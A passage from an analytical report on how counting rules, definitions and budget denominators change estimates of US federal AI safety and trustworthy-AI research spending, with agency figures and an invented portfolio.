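| All AI, later estimate | $4,191.3M | 2.4% |

Official figures for a single agency vary by as much. For NSF in fiscal year 2024, the two supplements give figures from $400.1M (core AI, as enacted) to $824.9M (all AI, actual spending). The 2026 edition of NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* gives $635.65M, with a footnote that the money may overlap with other topics. NSF's $20M of dedicated programs would be 5.0 percent of the lowest figure and 2.4 percent of the highest.

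Some of the growth in these denominators comes from a change in method. NIH reports a constant 40.3 percent of its large-scale data management research as AI. In the National Science and Technology Council's 2024 supplement, that share was a constant 30.5 percent, so NIH seems to have replaced one fixed percentage with another. For 2024, the year for which both documents give enacted or actual figures, the reported research budget rose by 1 percent between the two documents, from $1,310.6M to $1,328.4M, but its AI portion rose by 34 percent, from $399.7M to $535.2M. The new percentage accounts for about $130M of the increase in the AI portion, which is more than the primary-purpose estimate for trustworthy AI at NSF.

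Both sides of the ratio need the same counting rule. The federal total for all AI counts core programs in full and adds only what the National Science and Technology Council calls the "AI-applicable fractions" of other programs. An any-focus safety total doesn't follow this rule. For example, suppose a $10M robotics program includes $3M of AI research, of which $1M is for safety. An any-focus tally adds $10M to the safety total, but the federal total grows by only $3M. With enough programs like this, the calculated safety share could exceed 100 percent.

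A better match comes from counting mainly-safety awards in full and adding the estimated safety fractions of the others. In the invented portfolio, this gives $14M, close to the fractional total of $13.5M. A primary-purpose total is a better match for core AI, but still an imperfect one, because some awards that are mainly about AI safety may belong to programs with another emphasis. For example, the Department of Homeland Security reports research on AI security and assurance under cybersecurity.

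Even the broader denominator can leave out relevant money. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, attributes part of a $21.0M fall in its data management research to the end of several programs, including one called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Yet it reports no AI spending under data management, so some of that program's money appears to have been left out of the official AI total. If so, a tally that includes the full program would count money in its numerator that is missing from its denominator.

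As with TRAILS, multi-year awards also have to be booked the same way in the numerator and the denominator. Suppose the funder in the invented portfolio also spends $55M on AI research with no safety content. Safety is then 13.5 percent of the total if the institute is booked in full in both, and 12.3 percent if it is booked by year in both. Booking it in full in the numerator and by year in the denominator gives 16.1 percent.

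### Does the definition matter more than the method?

Robustness and safety research is the largest of the Federation's four directions, with about 6 percent of the computing directorate's AI funds, or $48M of $800M a year. Counting only this direction, still by primary purpose, cuts the total from $80–120M to $48M, a drop of 40 to 60 percent. Adding interpretability, at about 2 percent, raises it to $64M.

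In this case, narrowing the definition to robustness divides the total by 1.7 to 2.5. That is a somewhat larger effect than switching from the any-focus rule to the primary-purpose rule for grants, which divides it by 1.2 to 1.8. Counting programs instead of grants changes the total more than either. But the $48M is uncertain because the five-year sample probably contains only 15 to 30 awards that are mainly about robustness. Even if all awards are the same size, sampling error alone is about $17M to $24M either way.

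The counting rule matters more when safety is defined narrowly, because narrow definitions create more mixed-purpose awards. The Federation gives the example of a project with interpretability as its primary direction and robustness as its secondary one. Under the broad definition, both count as safety, so the project may not need splitting. If only robustness counts, the project is a mixed-purpose award, which the primary-purpose rule leaves out and the any-focus rule includes in full.

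Suppose half the safety work in every award in the invented portfolio is about fairness, and a narrower definition excludes it. The safety shares then fall to 45, 12.5 and 10 percent.

| Method | Broad definition | Narrow definition |
|---|---|---|
| Any-focus rule | $45M | $45M |
| Fixed weights of 100 and 40 percent | $21M | $18M |
| Fractional counting | $13.5M | $6.75M |
| Primary-purpose rule | $5M | $0 |

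Only the total from fractional counting falls by half, as it should. The any-focus total doesn't change because every award still includes some safety work. The primary-purpose total drops to zero because the ten small grants are now 45 percent safety and 55 percent other research. Someone comparing the effects of method and definition would therefore get a different answer depending on the method they started with.

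A keyword search is another way to set a definition, and it can produce a similar number. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found trustworthy AI terms in 14 percent of AI papers, and 14 percent of $800M is $112M. That is well within the primary-purpose range, but it doesn't confirm the Federation's estimate because CSET counted papers instead of dollars. CSET also called its set of papers "admittedly flawed" and used it only as a step toward finding clusters of relevant research.

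### Comparing sizes, funders and years

A rough estimate of scale can stay the same when the method changes. Every method puts trustworthy AI at less than a fifth of NSF's AI funding, so we can safely say that most of the money goes to other research, even after allowing for sampling error. The claim that NSF spends about $100M a year on trustworthy AI is much weaker, because counting only dedicated programs gives a fifth of that amount. Even the order of magnitude can change when a few large awards have small safety shares, as in the earlier example of three awards with totals from $1M to $22M.

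Rankings are more sensitive to the method than totals are. Suppose a second funder makes only small grants, totaling $12M, and each is 90 percent safety. It would rank above the first funder under the primary-purpose rule, with $12M against $5M, but below it under fractional counting, with $10.8M against $13.5M, and under the any-focus rule, with $12M against $45M.

The counting method could also change which federal agency ranks higher. For fiscal year 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, requested a $30M increase for computing infrastructure to test AI systems for dangerous uses. That increase alone is larger than NSF's $20M of dedicated programs, so NNSA ranks higher when counting by program, but NSF is far ahead when counting by grant. The comparison is loose because the $30M was a request and would pay for computers, which some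 tallies would not count as safety spending.

The choice of denominator can also change how agencies rank. In Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis*, NSF leads in core AI for fiscal year 2025 with $494 million, and NIH is third with $309 million. When AI in other programs is included, NIH leads with $1.12 billion and NSF has $690.5 million.

If a main aim always gets at least half of an award's money, a funder's true safety spending is between half its primary-purpose total and its full any-focus total. One funder therefore certainly spends more on safety than another if half its primary-purpose total exceeds the other's any-focus total. For example, a rival would need more than $90M in awards mainly about safety to be certain of ranking above the first funder, whose any-focus total is $45M. Most real rankings won't meet this test and will need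 estimates of the share of each award that goes to safety.

Trends are reliable only if the mix of awards stays roughly constant. If a funder doubles every kind of award, every method shows a doubling. If the funder in the invented portfolio doubles only its ten small safety grants, growth is 100 percent under the primary-purpose rule, 33 percent under fractional counting and 11 percent under the any-focus rule. If the funder instead raises the safety share of its twenty mixed grants from 25 to 45 percent, fractional counting shows growth of 30 percent and the other methods show none. In the nanotechnology audits, growth barely changed after correction, partly because errors in different agencies' figures offset each other.

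The booking method can create a trend where there isn't one. Suppose the funder repeats its thirty small grants the next year while the institute continues its work. The any-focus total falls from $45M to $25M if the institute's funding is booked in full at the start, but stays at $29M if that funding is booked by year.

Trends in safety's percentage of AI research also depend on the denominator. According to NITRD's figures for fiscal year 2022 and the later estimates for 2025, core AI grew by 28 percent over those three years and all AI by 43 percent, including supplemental funds. If safety spending had grown by 35 percent, its share would have risen against core AI and fallen against all AI. (Some of the growth in all AI presumably comes from changes like NIH's new percentage.)

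NSF's own AI total rises 3 percent between the 2024 plan and the 2026 request, while the total for NSF in the National Science and Technology Council's tables falls 37 percent between 2024 actual spending and the 2026 request. If safety programs received $20M in both years, their share would stay at about 3.1 percent of the first total but rise from 2.4 to 3.9 percent of the second. That rise may not have happened, because the 2026 figure is a proposal. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* reports that Congress gave all five agencies it reviewed more for 2026 than the President had requested.
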